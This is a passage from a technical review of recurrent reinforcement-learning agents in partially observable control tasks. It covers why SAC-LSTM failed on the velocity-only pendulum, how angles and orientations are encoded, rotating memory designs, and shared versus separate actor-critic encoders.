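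The LSTM's output makes this awkward, because the rest of the agent receives the cell's value only through a tanh. Suppose the cell stores one unit per radian. A movement of 10 degrees changes $\tanh(c)$ by 0.17 near $c=0$ but by only about 0.0015 near $c=3$. The network can avoid this saturation by scaling the sum down. But if 80 radians correspond to a cell value of 1, a full turn changes the cell by only 0.08, and the actor needs a function that rises and falls nearly 13 times as the cell goes from 0 to 1, and as many times again between 0 and -1.

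Ordinary networks are bad at learning such functions beyond the range of their training data. The function computed by a network with rectified linear units has finitely many straight pieces, so it becomes a straight line far enough out. A tanh network levels off to a constant. Liu Ziyin, Tilman Hartwig and Masahito Ueda proved both statements in 2020 and showed the resulting failures in experiments. An actor trained only on sums within one turn of zero therefore cannot be expected to give the right torque after three turns.

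The network could avoid the growing sum by remembering the sine and cosine of the angle and rotating them at every step. With $\delta=0.05\,\omega_{t+1}$, the update is

$$\begin{aligned}
\cos\theta_{t+1}&=\cos\delta\,\cos\theta_t-\sin\delta\,\sin\theta_t,\\
\sin\theta_{t+1}&=\sin\delta\,\cos\theta_t+\cos\delta\,\sin\theta_t .
\end{aligned}$$

Both numbers stay between −1 and 1, and a full turn brings them back to where they started. But an LSTM has no operation that does this exactly. A forget gate can multiply the old cosine by $\cos\delta$, which is at least 0.92 at these speeds. The other product has to come from the input gate and the candidate, using the old sine as it appears after the output gate and the tanh. The input gate is never negative, so the candidate must also supply the correct sign for each direction of rotation. If the approximation shrinks the pair by 1% per step, 13%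 of its length remains after 200 steps. A constant error of 0.01 radians per step adds up to 2 radians, enough to confuse upright with well past horizontal. (Some later designs have memories that rotate by construction.)

This mechanism is a real difficulty for a network that relies on adding up velocities, but it is less severe in the pendulum than the figure of 80 radians suggests. As the rod rises past horizontal, gravity slows it by more than the motor can offset, so it cannot stay at the speed limit for a full turn. The rod also doesn't usually turn many times. With the motor off, a rod that starts at 1 radian per second goes over the top only if it starts within about 15 degrees of upright. A policy that swings the rod up and holds it there also has little need for repeated turns. Poor extrapolation after three turns could ruin some episodes, but it doesn't easily explain why an agent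 fails to learn the task at all.

A more basic problem with the explanation is that even a perfect sum of the velocities gives only the change in angle since the start, and the starting angle is random. An agent that only adds up velocities therefore cannot determine the pendulum's angle without some other source of information, however well it handles periodicity.

### The angle is in the changes of speed

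Gravity provides that information. The source code reproduced in *OpenAI Pendulum-v0* computes the new velocity from the old one, the angle and the torque. With its constants (gravity 10, mass 1 and length 1) and the time step of 0.05 seconds that also appears in a reimplementation by Google (2020), the equations reduce to

$$\omega_{t+1}=\omega_t+0.75\sin\theta_t+0.15\,a_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+0.05\,\omega_{t+1},$$

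where $a_t$ is the torque. (They hold as long as the velocity stays below its limit.) An agent that knows its last torque can solve for the sine of the angle:

$$\sin\theta_t=\frac{\omega_{t+1}-\omega_t-0.15\,a_t}{0.75}.$$

A sine usually fits two angles, one above the horizontal and one below. The next step distinguishes them if the rod is moving. Suppose the agent applies a torque of 1 twice and observes velocities of 1.49, 2.00 and 2.57. Subtracting 0.15 from each change and dividing by 0.75 gives sines of 0.48 and 0.56. A sine of 0.48 fits a rod either 29 or 151 degrees from upright. Between the two readings the rod turned by 0.1 radians, which would raise the sine to 0.56 if it started at 29 degrees, or lower it to 0.39 if it started at 151. The second sine was 0.56, so the rod started at 29 degrees.

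The agent can therefore find the angle from three velocities and two torques, without summing velocities over the episode or knowing the starting angle. The first change in velocity narrows the belief from the whole circle to two possible angles, and the second usually leaves one. The agent can repeat this at any time, so an old error need not stay in its memory. At exactly zero velocity the ambiguity remains, but a small push soon resolves it, because an upright rod falls and a hanging rod swings back.

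If the agent does not know its past torques, the calculation becomes much less certain. The torque can change the velocity by up to 0.30 per step, which leaves the sine uncertain by up to 0.4 either way, or about 24 degrees near upright. If the torques were random and independent, the agent could average over several steps. For torques drawn uniformly from the allowed range, ten steps would reduce the typical error in the sine from 0.23 to about 0.07. To combine those readings, the agent would have to know how far the rod had turned between them, so it would again need to sum velocities, though only over those steps.

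A good policy's torques are not random, however, and they can hide the signal that the agent needs. When the rod leans 10 degrees from upright, gravity adds 0.13 to its velocity at each step. A torque of −0.87 cancels this, so the velocity stays constant as though the rod were upright. A deterministic policy could in principle compute its past torques, since they depend only on observations it has already received. But SAC samples its actions at random during training, and its replay buffer also contains torques chosen by older policies, so a network that receives only the velocities can't reconstruct the torques exactly.

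Past rewards give away even more. The documentation defines the reward as

$$r_{t+1}=-\big(\theta_t^2+0.1\,\omega_t^2+0.001\,a_t^2\big),$$

with the angle measured between $-\pi$ and $\pi$. An agent that knows the velocity can subtract its contribution and take a square root to find the size of the angle. The torque term is at most 0.004, so ignoring it causes an error of less than 4 degrees even near upright, and a much smaller one elsewhere. The sign follows from the direction of motion. If the velocity is positive and the size of the angle is growing, for instance, the angle is positive.

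| Input to the network | What it reveals about the angle |
|---|---|
| Velocities | The sine to within 0.4 from one change of speed, more from a longer run |
| Velocities and past torques | The exact sine from one change of speed, the angle from two if the rod is moving |
| Velocities and past rewards | The size of the angle to within 4 degrees, and its sign once the rod moves |

An agent that receives its rewards therefore has something close to an angle sensor, so it can learn the velocity-only pendulum without adding up velocities over a long period.

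### What the LSTM agent received

The difference in inputs may thus matter more than the difference in architecture. The VRM received past actions and rewards. In their appendix, Han and colleagues describe the rival agent's LSTM as receiving "raw observations" and do not mention past actions. Ni and colleagues, in a later table of earlier recurrent agents' designs, also listed this one as receiving only observations, with a context length of 64 steps.

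The paper is less clear about rewards. Its description of the method includes the reward in the observation $x_t$, so the LSTM's input might include it too. But its list of tasks gives the velocity-only pendulum a one-dimensional observation, which leaves no room for a reward. Together with Ni and colleagues' table, this makes it likely that SAC-LSTM received neither.

If so, the VRM agent could calculate the angle from its last few inputs, while SAC-LSTM had to estimate it from incomplete evidence. The VRM's training objective also fits this task unusually well, because predicting the next velocity requires the sine of the angle and predicting the reward requires the angle's size. SAC-LSTM had to learn to use both through its actor and critic. The VRM agent performed better overall, but the two agents differed in inputs, training objective and number of networks, so the comparison doesn't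 show which difference was responsible.

The robot tasks are also evidence against periodicity as the explanation. SAC-LSTM fell behind the VRM agent on the velocity-only versions of Hopper, Ant and Walker2d too, although these robots' joints have limited ranges, so their angles never wrap around as the pendulum's does. The robots also start each episode in nearly the same pose. Since periodic angles can't explain the robot results, either the pendulum and the robots posed separate problems that produced similar results, or one cause affected both.

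### Two later tests

In 2022, Ni and colleagues used the velocity-only pendulum to test the effect of a shared encoder, a feature of SAC-LSTM. They trained one agent whose actor and critic shared a recurrent network and another whose actor and critic had separate ones, with all other settings the same. They report in the main text that the shared version failed to learn the task, but in the appendix only that it did worse than the separate version. They suspect that the critic's gradients overwhelm the actor's in a shared network, and they connect their result with SAC-LSTM's poor performance.

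The separate version is important for the question of periodicity because it used an ordinary recurrent network with no special treatment of angles, and nothing trained it to predict observations. In the guide to their code, Ni and colleagues rate Pendulum-V as extremely simple and recommend it as a sanity check. Training and evaluation together take less than 20 minutes on a graphics processor. The task has a hidden, periodic angle and a random start, so those features alone can't be enough to make a recurrent agent fail. The guide also puts velocity-only robot tasks in its hardest group because they require "long-term inference".

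Both versions had the same inputs, so this experiment isolates the effect of sharing. It doesn't rule out missing inputs as a cause of the original failure. An agent with separate networks might still fail without past actions and rewards as inputs, and a shared network might do better with them.

The original failure appears to be repeatable. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ODE-based Recurrent Model-free Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs*, compared SAC-LSTM, the VRM agent and their own new design on the pendulum and the pole on a cart, averaging results over five runs. SAC-LSTM needed more training than the others and failed on the velocity-only pendulum. Zhao and colleagues built SAC-LSTM to Han and colleagues' settings, so its failure makes it less likely that the original result was due to chance but adds no evidence about the cause.

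Their own agent learned the task. It uses a GRU followed by a small network that represents an ordinary differential equation (ODE), a rule for how a quantity changes continuously in time. At each step the GRU first produces a vector $\tilde h_t$, and a numerical solver then moves it forward:

$$h_t=\tilde h_t+\int_t^{t+\Delta t}f_\theta(h(s))\,ds .$$

Zhao and colleagues attribute their results to the ability of ODEs to model physical systems. The comparison with SAC-LSTM doesn't establish this, because their agent also received past actions and rewards and had separate encoders for the actor and the critic. A test of different solvers gives the claim little support. The simplest, Euler's method, adds only a small multiple of $f_\theta(\tilde h_t)$ when it takes a single step. It scored 998 on the velocity-only Ant, compared with 1,045 for a much more accurate method, and 612 compared with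 683 on the velocity-only Walker. Euler's method scored higher on the versions without velocities. They found no clear relation between the solver's complexity and performance.

They also checked whether the agent's memory reflected the hidden angle. For one pendulum episode, they projected the agent's 201 context vectors onto a plane and coloured each point by the angle's distance from its starting value. Points with similar colours lay close together. This is weak evidence that the agent tracked the angle, because both the angle and the network's memory change gradually during an episode, so points from neighbouring steps would tend to be close together and similarly coloured anyway.

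Their results on the robots allow a further comparison. The table gives average scores for three of the agents.

| Task | SAC-LSTM | VRM | ODE-based agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, no velocities | 946 ± 47 | 1,040 ± 75 | 1,243 ± 43 |
| Ant, velocities only | 690 ± 34 | 981 ± 63 | 998 ± 93 |
| Walker, no velocities | 971 ± 103 | 1,121 ± 167 | 1,487 ± 81 |
| Walker, velocities only | 491 ± 38 | 551 ± 30 | 612 ± 27 |
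| Hopper, no velocities | 1,236 ± 39 | 1,851 ± 61 | 2,455 ± 87 |
| Hopper, velocities only | 890 ± 43 | 1,652 ± 67 | 1,545 ± 104 |

Zhao and colleagues write that SAC-LSTM failed on almost all of these tasks, but it still reached 91% of the VRM agent's score on Ant, 87% on Walker and 67% on Hopper when velocities were hidden. When it saw only velocities, it reached 70%, 89% and 54%. Hiding the positions instead of the velocities therefore widened the gap on Ant and Hopper and slightly narrowed it on Walker. SAC-LSTM was also well behind on Hopper when it could see the joint angles, so at least part of its weakness does not come from having to recover positions from velocities.

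When Zhao and colleagues gave the actor and critic of their own agent a shared encoder, its score fell only modestly, from 612 to 584 on the velocity-only Walker and from 1,487 to 1,336 on the Walker without velocities. Their agent differs from SAC-LSTM in other ways, including a penalty on abrupt changes in its context vector. Sharing an encoder may do more damage when the network also lacks useful inputs or a constraint like this penalty.

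On the Walker without velocities, the only task where the inputs were compared, the agent scored 1,276 with observations alone, 1,065 when it also received past actions, 1,396 with past rewards instead, and 1,487 with both. Adding only past actions lowered the score, so extra information does not always help, at least in a task where the hidden quantities are velocities. This result can't be carried over to the pendulum, where the equations give a specific reason why past torques should be useful.

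### How to separate the explanations

The shared encoder has the best experimental support as a cause of SAC-LSTM's failure, because Ni and colleagues varied it alone on the same task. Missing actions and rewards remain a plausible cause. The simulator's equations support this explanation, but none of these studies tested it directly. Periodicity may have made learning harder for an agent with poor inputs, but it isn't a sufficient explanation. The lack of a predictive model isn't either, since Ni and colleagues' agent succeeded without one.

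*Robust Recurrent Reinforcement Learning under Evolving Hidden Disturbances* (2023) compares a recurrent agent with and without its past actions on the ordinary pendulum and under several disturbances. In one of these conditions, the angular velocity is hidden but the sine and cosine of the angle remain visible. The same comparison with the angle hidden instead would provide the missing test for the question here.

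A suitable experiment would start from SAC-LSTM and vary the encoder and the inputs independently. The encoder could be shared or separate, and the inputs could be velocities alone, velocities with actions, velocities with rewards, or all three, giving eight agents. If sharing alone caused the failure, agents with separate encoders should succeed even with only velocities. If the cause was missing inputs, adding past actions should be enough for the shared version to succeed. Both changes might be necessary, which an experiment that varies only one of them could miss.

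Each agent should also be trained from two kinds of start, the usual random angle and a fixed one with the rod hanging down. With a fixed start, the sum of velocities is enough to determine the angle. If an agent that sees only velocities succeeds from the fixed start, its difficulty was finding the starting angle. If it fails, the experimenter can add the running sum as an input in one run and the sine and cosine of the same angle in another. Both inputs give the rod's position, but only the sine and cosine remove the periodicity. If the agent does much better with the sine and cosine, that would be direct evidence for Han and colleagues' explanation. If it fails with both, that would suggest a problem with the training method.

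This would not take much computing. With ten seeds for each combination of agent and start, the main experiment has 160 runs. At 20 minutes each, they would take about 53 hours on one graphics processor.

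## From 2018: representing angles and positions so that a memory can use them

In the velocity-only pendulum, the agent has to infer an angle it never observes. Observed angles can also cause problems. Sensors and simulators often report them between −180 and 180 degrees, so the reading jumps from one end of the range to the other when a joint turns past 180 degrees.

Suppose an agent reads a joint's angle every 0.05 seconds and estimates its speed from successive readings. If the joint turns from 179 to 181 degrees, the second reading is −179. The joint moved 2 degrees, at 0.7 radians per second, but the readings differ by −358 degrees, which implies −125 radians per second. The error is a full turn per step however slowly the joint moves. That is about 126 radians per second, far above the pendulum's speed limit of 8 radians per second.

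A memory makes such an error last. If the network keeps a running average of the speed, with 90% of the old value and 10% of the new one at each step, the false reading shifts the average by 12.6 radians per second, and 4.4 of that remains after ten more steps. A network can learn to correct the jump, but the correction also has to be abrupt, and the agent may have little experience near the limit from which to learn it.

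Lee and Kim (2019), in *Amplifying the Imitation Effect for Reinforcement Learning of UCAV's Mission Execution*, describe the same problem for a simulated combat aircraft. When an angle changes from 10 to 350 degrees, the agent treats a change of 20 degrees as one of 340. They replaced each angle with the corresponding point on a circle.

### Two numbers for one angle

The coordinates of that point are the cosine and sine of the angle. At 179 and −179 degrees the cosine is −0.9998 both times, and the sine goes from 0.017 to −0.017, so a small movement causes a small change in the input. The network can still find how far the joint turned between two readings $\theta$ and $\theta'$, because

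$$\sin(\theta'-\theta)=\sin\theta'\cos\theta-\cos\theta'\sin\theta .$$

In the example this gives 0.035, and dividing by 0.05 gives the correct speed of 0.7 radians per second.

A single number can't represent every angle uniquely without a jump. Suppose a code $f(\theta)$ never jumps, and let $d(\theta)=f(\theta)-f(\theta+180^\circ)$. Adding $180^\circ$ to $\theta$ swaps the two terms, so $d$ changes sign. Since $d$ has no jumps either, it must be zero somewhere in that half turn, and there two opposite angles have the same code. For example, the sine is zero for both an upright and a hanging pendulum.

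The encoding discards the number of turns, since 10 and 370 degrees are the same point on the circle. This doesn't matter for a pendulum, but it would for a joint that winds up a cable. The agent would then need another input, or a memory that counts the turns.

### A robot whose joints have no stops

In *Around the World* (October 2026), Flores Alvarez, Lintu and Hong tested the encoding on MiNI-Q, a 270-gram four-legged robot. Its eight joints can rotate without limit, so it can walk on either side of its body. The policy has no recurrent network. It receives the last three joint readings, taken 0.02 seconds apart, but no measured joint velocities. A jump of a full turn between consecutive readings would look like a speed of 314 radians per second.

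For each joint, the policy observes the sine and cosine of both the offset from a reference posture and the reference angle. These make up 64 of its 86 inputs. If two angles are $\delta$ radians apart, their points on the circle are $2\sin(\delta/2)$ apart, which is never less than 64% of $\delta$, so the encoding doesn't make different postures look nearly the same.

Flores Alvarez and colleagues also trained a version that received the raw angles, and compared the two in simulation.

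| Measure | Sine and cosine | Raw angles |
|---|---|---|
| Forward speed as a share of the command, upright | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| Forward speed as a share of the command, upside down | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| Turning speed as a share of the command | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Time to recover after a drop (at most 10 seconds counted) | 6.9 s | 9.7 s |

Each version had only one training run, so chance may explain some of the differences. A third version, which practised only gentle upright starts, reached 0.76 upright, so the drop to 0.78 with raw angles is not very informative. But the third version still reached 0.80 upside down, which makes the fall to 0.21 with raw angles harder to dismiss.

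The program turns a posture over by replacing a hip angle $a$ with $\pi-a$, which suggests a reason. If the hip's reference angle is close to zero when the robot is upright, it is close to 180 degrees when upside down. Near 180 degrees, a tiny change of posture can make the raw reading jump from one end of its range to the other.

### When the angle is the action

Angles can also cause problems when they are a network's output. In *Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yuan, Hasanbeig and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated Mars rover with DDPG, the memoryless counterpart of RDPG. The rover's action was a direction of travel, with −1 standing for 0 degrees and 1 for 360. DDPG performed very poorly and tended to choose −1 or 1.

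Yuan and colleagues believe the actor got stuck because the algorithm treated the two limits of the range as different directions, although they are the same. Suppose the best direction is 10 degrees and the actor currently chooses 350. The actor follows the slope of the critic's estimate, which rises towards 360 degrees, where the range ends. The best direction is only 10 degrees past that point, but its action lies near −1, at the other end of the range. To reach it in small steps, the actor would have to go back through all the worse directions.

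The actor learned better when it instead produced a sine and a cosine, scaled so that their squares added up to 1. Yuan and colleagues give no scores for this comparison, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

The encoding can also make no difference. In *IP-GNO* (November 2026), Kumar, Jhari and colleagues trained networks to estimate the voltage, including its phase angle, at each point of an electricity grid. In a controlled test, the average error was 0.0748 degrees when the network predicted the sine and cosine, and 0.0711 when it predicted the angle directly. The difference was within the variation between training runs. This was supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. The angles also seem to have stayed within a few degrees of zero, far from the jump. For the same reason, using the sine and cosine would probably help little with a robot knee that bends through only 90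 degrees.

### Networks with a built-in cycle

Some tasks have a cycle that is not a joint angle, such as the time of day or the stages of a stride. Sharma and Kitani (2018), in *Phase-Parametric Policies for Reinforcement Learning in Cyclic Environments*, built networks whose weights depend on the phase $p$, an angle that marks the current point in the cycle. Each layer has four complete sets of weights, spaced a quarter of a cycle apart, and a smooth closed curve connects them. Let $w$ be the fraction of the way from one set, $\beta_1$, to the next, $\beta_2$, and let $\beta_0$ and $\beta_3$ be the sets before and after these two. The layer then uses the weights

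$$\begin{aligned}
W_p=\beta_1&+\tfrac{w}{2}(\beta_2-\beta_0)+w^2\big(\beta_0-\tfrac52\beta_1+2\beta_2-\tfrac12\beta_3\big)\\
&+\tfrac{w^3}{2}\big(3\beta_1-3\beta_2+\beta_3-\beta_0\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The formula gives $\beta_1$ at $w=0$ and $\beta_2$ at $w=1$. After the fourth set, the curve returns to the first, so the weights never jump.

The recurrent version is a GRU in which every weight matrix follows such a curve, so the rule for updating the memory changes over the cycle. The network receives the phase at every step rather than inferring it.

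In one test, a drone crossed a grid with moving obstacles while wind blew from one of eight directions. The wind direction served as the phase, and at each step the wind pushed the drone with a fixed probability. The recurrent agents had to remember how the obstacles moved, while the memoryless ones observed the last three states. The rival networks had ordinary weights and received the phase as an extra input. The table gives average returns, where higher is better.

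| Probability of a push | GRU, phase as input | GRU, cyclic weights | Memoryless, phase as input | Memoryless, cyclic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | −1.6 | 2.4 | −0.5 |
| 0.4 | −26.0 | −4.6 | 1.9 | −1.8 |
| 1.0 | −13.7 | −2.9 | −4.0 | −1.8 |

Cyclic weights helped the GRU a lot whenever there was wind, but helped the memoryless network only when the wind was strong. In all three rows, the memoryless networks did better than the recurrent ones. Sharma and Kitani suggest this is because a recurrent network must also learn what to retain, and because it trains on neighbouring steps that resemble each other. The networks without cyclic weights apparently received the phase as a single number that jumps at the end of the cycle, so the test doesn't show whether a sine and cosine would have worked as well as cyclic weights.

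Sharma and Kitani also trained memoryless policies for the Hopper and Walker robots, with a phase calculated from the body's height. After 10,000 episodes, the cyclic policies were well behind ordinary policies that received the phase. After 40,000, they were slightly ahead on Hopper (2,630 against 2,559) and clearly ahead on Walker (4,492 against 3,741). According to Sharma and Kitani, the cyclic policies started slowly because a robot that falls early in its stride gets no practice with the weights for the later phases.

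### Orientations in three dimensions

An object that can turn about any axis is harder to describe than a joint. Three angles (roll, pitch and yaw) specify its orientation, but they jump at some orientations. A quaternion has four numbers and changes smoothly, but $q$ and $-q$ represent the same orientation. Yi Zhou and colleagues showed in 2019 that a representation with neither jumps nor duplicates needs at least five numbers. A rotation matrix has nine, but its first two columns determine the third, so six are enough in practice.

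At a robotics conference in 2025, Schuck, Brüdigam and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Lie Group Orientations for Robotics*, compared six codes for the observation and six for the action, in all 36 combinations. For the action they recommend a rotation vector $\tau$, whose direction is the axis and whose length is the angle of the turn. The new orientation is

$$s'=s\cdot\mathrm{Exp}(\tau),$$

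where $\mathrm{Exp}$ converts the vector into a rotation. In most of their experiments an action could turn the object by at most 18 degrees, so the vector stayed far from half a turn, where opposite vectors describe the same rotation.

In one task, a simulated robot arm had to turn its hand to a random orientation. Agents whose actions were rotation vectors learned fastest. Agents that observed quaternions succeeded in only 40 to 50% of attempts by the end of training, compared with 60 to 90% for agents that observed other codes. Each orientation has two quaternions, and one of the other codes keeps only one of them. This creates a jump, where a small rotation changes the code abruptly, but agents that observed this code still succeeded in 80 to 90% of attempts. In this task, having two codes for one orientation apparently did more harm than a jump. These policies had no memory, so the experiments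 show only which inputs and outputs suit a feedforward network.

### Memories that rotate

Encoding the input doesn't help when the agent must update a remembered angle from a velocity. The memory then has to rotate a sine and cosine pair, which an LSTM can do only approximately. A memory made of complex numbers can do this exactly, because multiplying a complex number by $e^{i\delta}$ adds $\delta$ to its angle, called its phase, without changing its length.

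Bhethanabhotla, Gavves and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Complex (valued) Memories*, put such a memory into recurrent PPO in September 2026. They used the unitary recurrent network, which Martín Arjovsky and colleagues had introduced in 2016. Its update is

$$h_t=\phi\big(Uh_{t-1}+Vx_t\big),\qquad \phi(z)=\begin{cases}(|z|+b)\,\dfrac{z}{|z|}&\text{if }|z|+b\ge0,\\[4pt]0&\text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

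where $U$ is a unitary matrix, meaning that it preserves the length of any vector. Repeated multiplication by $U$ therefore makes gradients neither vanish nor explode. The function $\phi$ changes the length of each entry but not its phase. It can still shrink gradients, and there is no forget gate to clear out old content.

Bhethanabhotla and colleagues tried three versions. In two of them, $U$ is the same at every step, so it rotates the memory by the same amount each time, and a velocity can only add to it. In the third, the network computes $U$ from the current observation, as a product of several matrices. Some of these matrices multiply each entry by $e^{iw}$, where $w$ is a linear function of the encoded observation. If $w$ were 0.05 times the pendulum's velocity, one such matrix would rotate an entry by exactly as much as the pendulum turned. But other matrices mix the entries, so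 it isn't clear that a trained network works this way.

The three versions were compared with a GRU and with a GRU that has an additional training objective for memory, on seven tasks with five runs each. In two of the tasks, the agent observed only a robot's velocities. The version with an observation-dependent $U$ did substantially better than every other agent on Walker, but all the agents performed about equally well on HalfCheetah. The biggest gains came in tasks with no angle to track. In RockSample, where a rover uses an unreliable sensor to find rocks worth collecting, the original version earned about twice as much as the GRU on the smaller of two maps. In a T-maze with a corridor of length 75, the complex memories matched the GRU.

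The results on Walker are only weak evidence that a rotating memory helps to recover positions from velocities. HalfCheetah should have benefited too, and Bhethanabhotla and colleagues leave open what the phases encode. They also searched for good training settings for their own networks, while the GRU kept the benchmark's tuned settings. Their networks used more steps per update than the GRU, and these longer stretches of experience may by themselves have made it easier to learn what to remember.

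In another experiment, they also made the policy's output complex, with each action's probability proportional to the squared length of its output. They reasoned that an ordinary policy loses the phases because it receives the real and imaginary parts as separate inputs. But these parts are the cosine and sine of the phase, multiplied by the length, so the ordinary policy already had the information. The complex policies did about as well as the ordinary ones on most tasks.

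### Remembering places while moving

A robot that navigates by camera has a similar problem with positions. If a pillar is 3 metres straight ahead and the robot turns 90 degrees to the left, the pillar is now 3 metres to its right. Every remembered position $p$ must change with each movement, to

$$p'=Rp+t,$$

where $R$ is a rotation and $t$ a shift. The numbers in $R$ depend on the robot's latest movement, so the memory has to multiply its contents by its input.

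In *Spatially-Enhanced Recurrent Memory for Long-Range Mapless Navigation*, Yang, Frivik and colleagues (2025) tested whether recurrent networks can learn this. A simulated robot moved at random and received the coordinates of landmarks, a label of 0 or 1 for each, and its own exact movement since the last step. At the end, the network had to output every landmark's label and its coordinates relative to the robot's final position. The training was supervised, so sparse rewards could not explain a failure.

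An LSTM, a GRU and two newer linear recurrences, S4 and Mamba, recalled the labels perfectly but made large errors in the coordinates. The errors were larger for landmarks observed earlier, and S4 and Mamba did even worse than the LSTM. Since the networks recalled every label, they evidently had room to store something about each landmark, but they had not learned to combine views from different positions.

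Yang and colleagues' remedy, the spatially enhanced recurrent unit (SRU), adds one multiplication to the LSTM's candidate:

$$s_t=W_sx_t+b_s,\qquad \tilde c_t=\tanh\!\big(s_t\odot(b_c+U_ch_{t-1}+W_cx_t)\big).$$

The new factor $s_t$ depends only on the input, which here contains the robot's movement, so it can equal the cosine or sine of the latest turn. It multiplies the term computed from $h_{t-1}$. Unlike an LSTM's gates, it can be negative, so it can supply the sign that a rotation needs. A GRU can use the same factor in its candidate.

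The full version also changes the gates:

$$\begin{aligned}
r_t&=i_t\odot\big(1-(1-f_t)^2\big)+(1-i_t)\odot f_t^2,\\
c_t&=r_t\odot c_{t-1}+(1-r_t)\odot\tilde c_t .
\end{aligned}$$

With $f_t=0.9$, the fraction kept ranges from 0.81 to 0.99, depending on $i_t$, so the network can hold information for about 100 steps without pushing either gate very close to its limit. In the landmark test, the SRU recalled the labels as well as the LSTM did and kept coordinate errors low for both early and late landmarks.

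Yang and colleagues then used PPO to train a robot with legs and wheels to reach distant goals with one forward-facing depth camera and no map. The SRU learned to recall labels sooner than positions, so the researchers were concerned that training would converge on a policy that needed only the easier kind of memory. To prevent this, they trained two policies at once and penalised differences between them. They also switched off a random set of units and kept the same set off from step to step.

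With these measures, the agent performed 23.5% better overall than with existing recurrent units. It did 29.6% better than an agent with an explicit map and 105% better than one that received a stack of past observations. The last two figures compare whole navigation systems, so they don't isolate the effect of the new multiplication.

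## From 2021: was the network at fault, or the implementation?

By 2021, papers on new methods for partially observable tasks often included an ordinary recurrent agent for comparison, and it usually performed worse than the new method. Ni and colleagues list such results from five research areas: tasks with hidden positions or velocities, adaptation to an unknown task, robustness to the worst physical conditions, generalisation to unfamiliar physics, and rewards that arrive long after the actions that earned them. One common explanation was that specialised methods have built-in assumptions that help. A method for unknown tasks, for instance, can assume that the task stays the same throughout an episode, while a plain recurrent network has to learn this from rewards.

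Ni and colleagues suspected the implementations instead. They tabulated 18 earlier recurrent agents and found almost no two alike. Seven used the same recurrent network for the actor and the critic, and only five used TD3 or SAC, the off-policy algorithms that did best on fully observable control tasks. (TD3 is a successor of DDPG that trains two critics and uses the lower of their estimates.) Cost was one reason to avoid off-policy training. Clark and colleagues write that the cost had put recurrent off-policy agents out of reach for most researchers in the field.

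### A tuned agent against six specialised methods

Ni and colleagues built a recurrent off-policy agent with adjustable parts and compared it with six specialised methods, each on the tasks from its own paper. One was the variational recurrent model (VRM), and two were versions of variBAD, which trains a separate network to infer the unknown task. The other three were MRPO and EPOpt, which train memoryless policies to withstand changes in physics, and IMPALA+SR, which learns to link late rewards to earlier events.

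| Kind of task | Specialised method | Tasks where the recurrent agent did at least as well |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden velocities or hidden positions | VRM | 7 of 8 |
| Unknown goal, wind or target speed | variBAD, off-policy | 3 of 3 |
| Unknown running direction | variBAD, on-policy | 1 of 3 |
| Varied physics, including the worst cases | MRPO | 3 of 3 |
| Physics outside the training range | EPOpt | 2 of 2 |
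| Delayed rewards | IMPALA+SR | 2 of 2 |

This adds up to 18 of 21. The seven wins over VRM, which the main text gives as six, come from a comparison after 500,000 steps, because VRM was too slow to run for longer.

The recurrent agent won some comparisons by a large margin. In Key-to-Door, the agent can pick up a key, then collects apples, and can finally open a door for a bonus if it took the key. The recurrent agent opened the door in 99.6% of attempts and needed about a hundredth of the experience IMPALA+SR used. It also beat MRPO in the worst tenth of physical conditions, although MRPO trains for the worst cases and the recurrent agent trained for average performance.

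The three losses were on Walker with only velocities visible, and on Ant-Dir and Humanoid-Dir, where a robot must discover from its rewards which direction to run. Ni and colleagues were not surprised by the last two, since on-policy methods also beat off-policy ones when the direction is visible.

The way Ni and colleagues chose which results to report favours the recurrent agent. They ran each variant they tried four times and reported the one with the best average on each benchmark. With so few runs, the best of many variants will usually look better than it is, and for the tasks with hidden positions or velocities, the listed options allow 48 combinations of algorithm, network, inputs and context length. Ni and colleagues write that they did not tune the settings for each task separately, but their table of final results lists different inputs for each of the three tasks from off-policy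 variBAD. The specialised methods also had an advantage, because their inventors had developed them on these benchmarks.

Another result shows how much the settings matter. Ni and colleagues also trained "oracle" agents that observed the full state, and whose performance should be an upper limit for an agent that has to infer it. The recurrent agent often beat the oracles, which the researchers attribute to running the oracles with settings chosen for the recurrent agent.

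A well-tuned recurrent agent could probably compete with specialised methods, so the earlier poor results were not good evidence against recurrence. The recurrent agent was not always faster to train. On the velocity-only Hopper, it took 22.5 hours for a million steps, while VRM took 102 hours without a graphics processor. On Cheetah with varied physics, the recurrent agent took 7 hours, while MRPO took 0.4.

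### One recurrent network or two

Sharing one encoder between actor and critic saves computation, but it trains the network on two objectives at once. Ni and colleagues compared shared and separate encoders on the velocity-only pendulum and on Semi-Circle, where an agent moves in a plane to find a goal hidden on a half circle and is rewarded only when it is close. Only the agent with separate encoders learned Semi-Circle.

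They also measured the size of the gradients reaching the recurrent networks. The critic's and the actor's gradients differed greatly in scale, and the shared encoder received larger gradients than the separate encoders. Based on these measurements, they suspect that the critic's gradient overwhelms the actor's.

The critic's gradient can outgrow the actor's because it increases faster with the size of the rewards. The critic minimises a squared error, $(Q-\hat Q)^2$, whose gradient is $2(Q-\hat Q)\nabla Q$. If all rewards become ten times larger and the critic's estimates grow accordingly, both $(Q-\hat Q)$ and $\nabla Q$ grow tenfold, so the gradient grows a hundredfold. The actor's gradient is the slope of $Q$, which grows only tenfold. The balance between the two gradients therefore depends on the units of the reward, which have nothing to do with what the network should remember.

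There may be a second problem. With a shared encoder $h_\phi$, the actor's objective is $Q(h_\phi,\mu(h_\phi))$, and its gradient has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\phi}Q\big(h_\phi,\mu(h_\phi)\big)=\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a}\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial h}\frac{\partial h_\phi}{\partial\phi}+\frac{\partial Q}{\partial h}\frac{\partial h_\phi}{\partial\phi}.$$

The first part improves the action, and the second changes the hidden state to raise the critic's estimate, even if the action stays the same. Unless the program blocks this second path, training pushes the encoder to produce hidden states that the critic rates highly, whatever the history. With separate encoders the second part doesn't exist, because the actor's encoder can affect the estimate only through the action.

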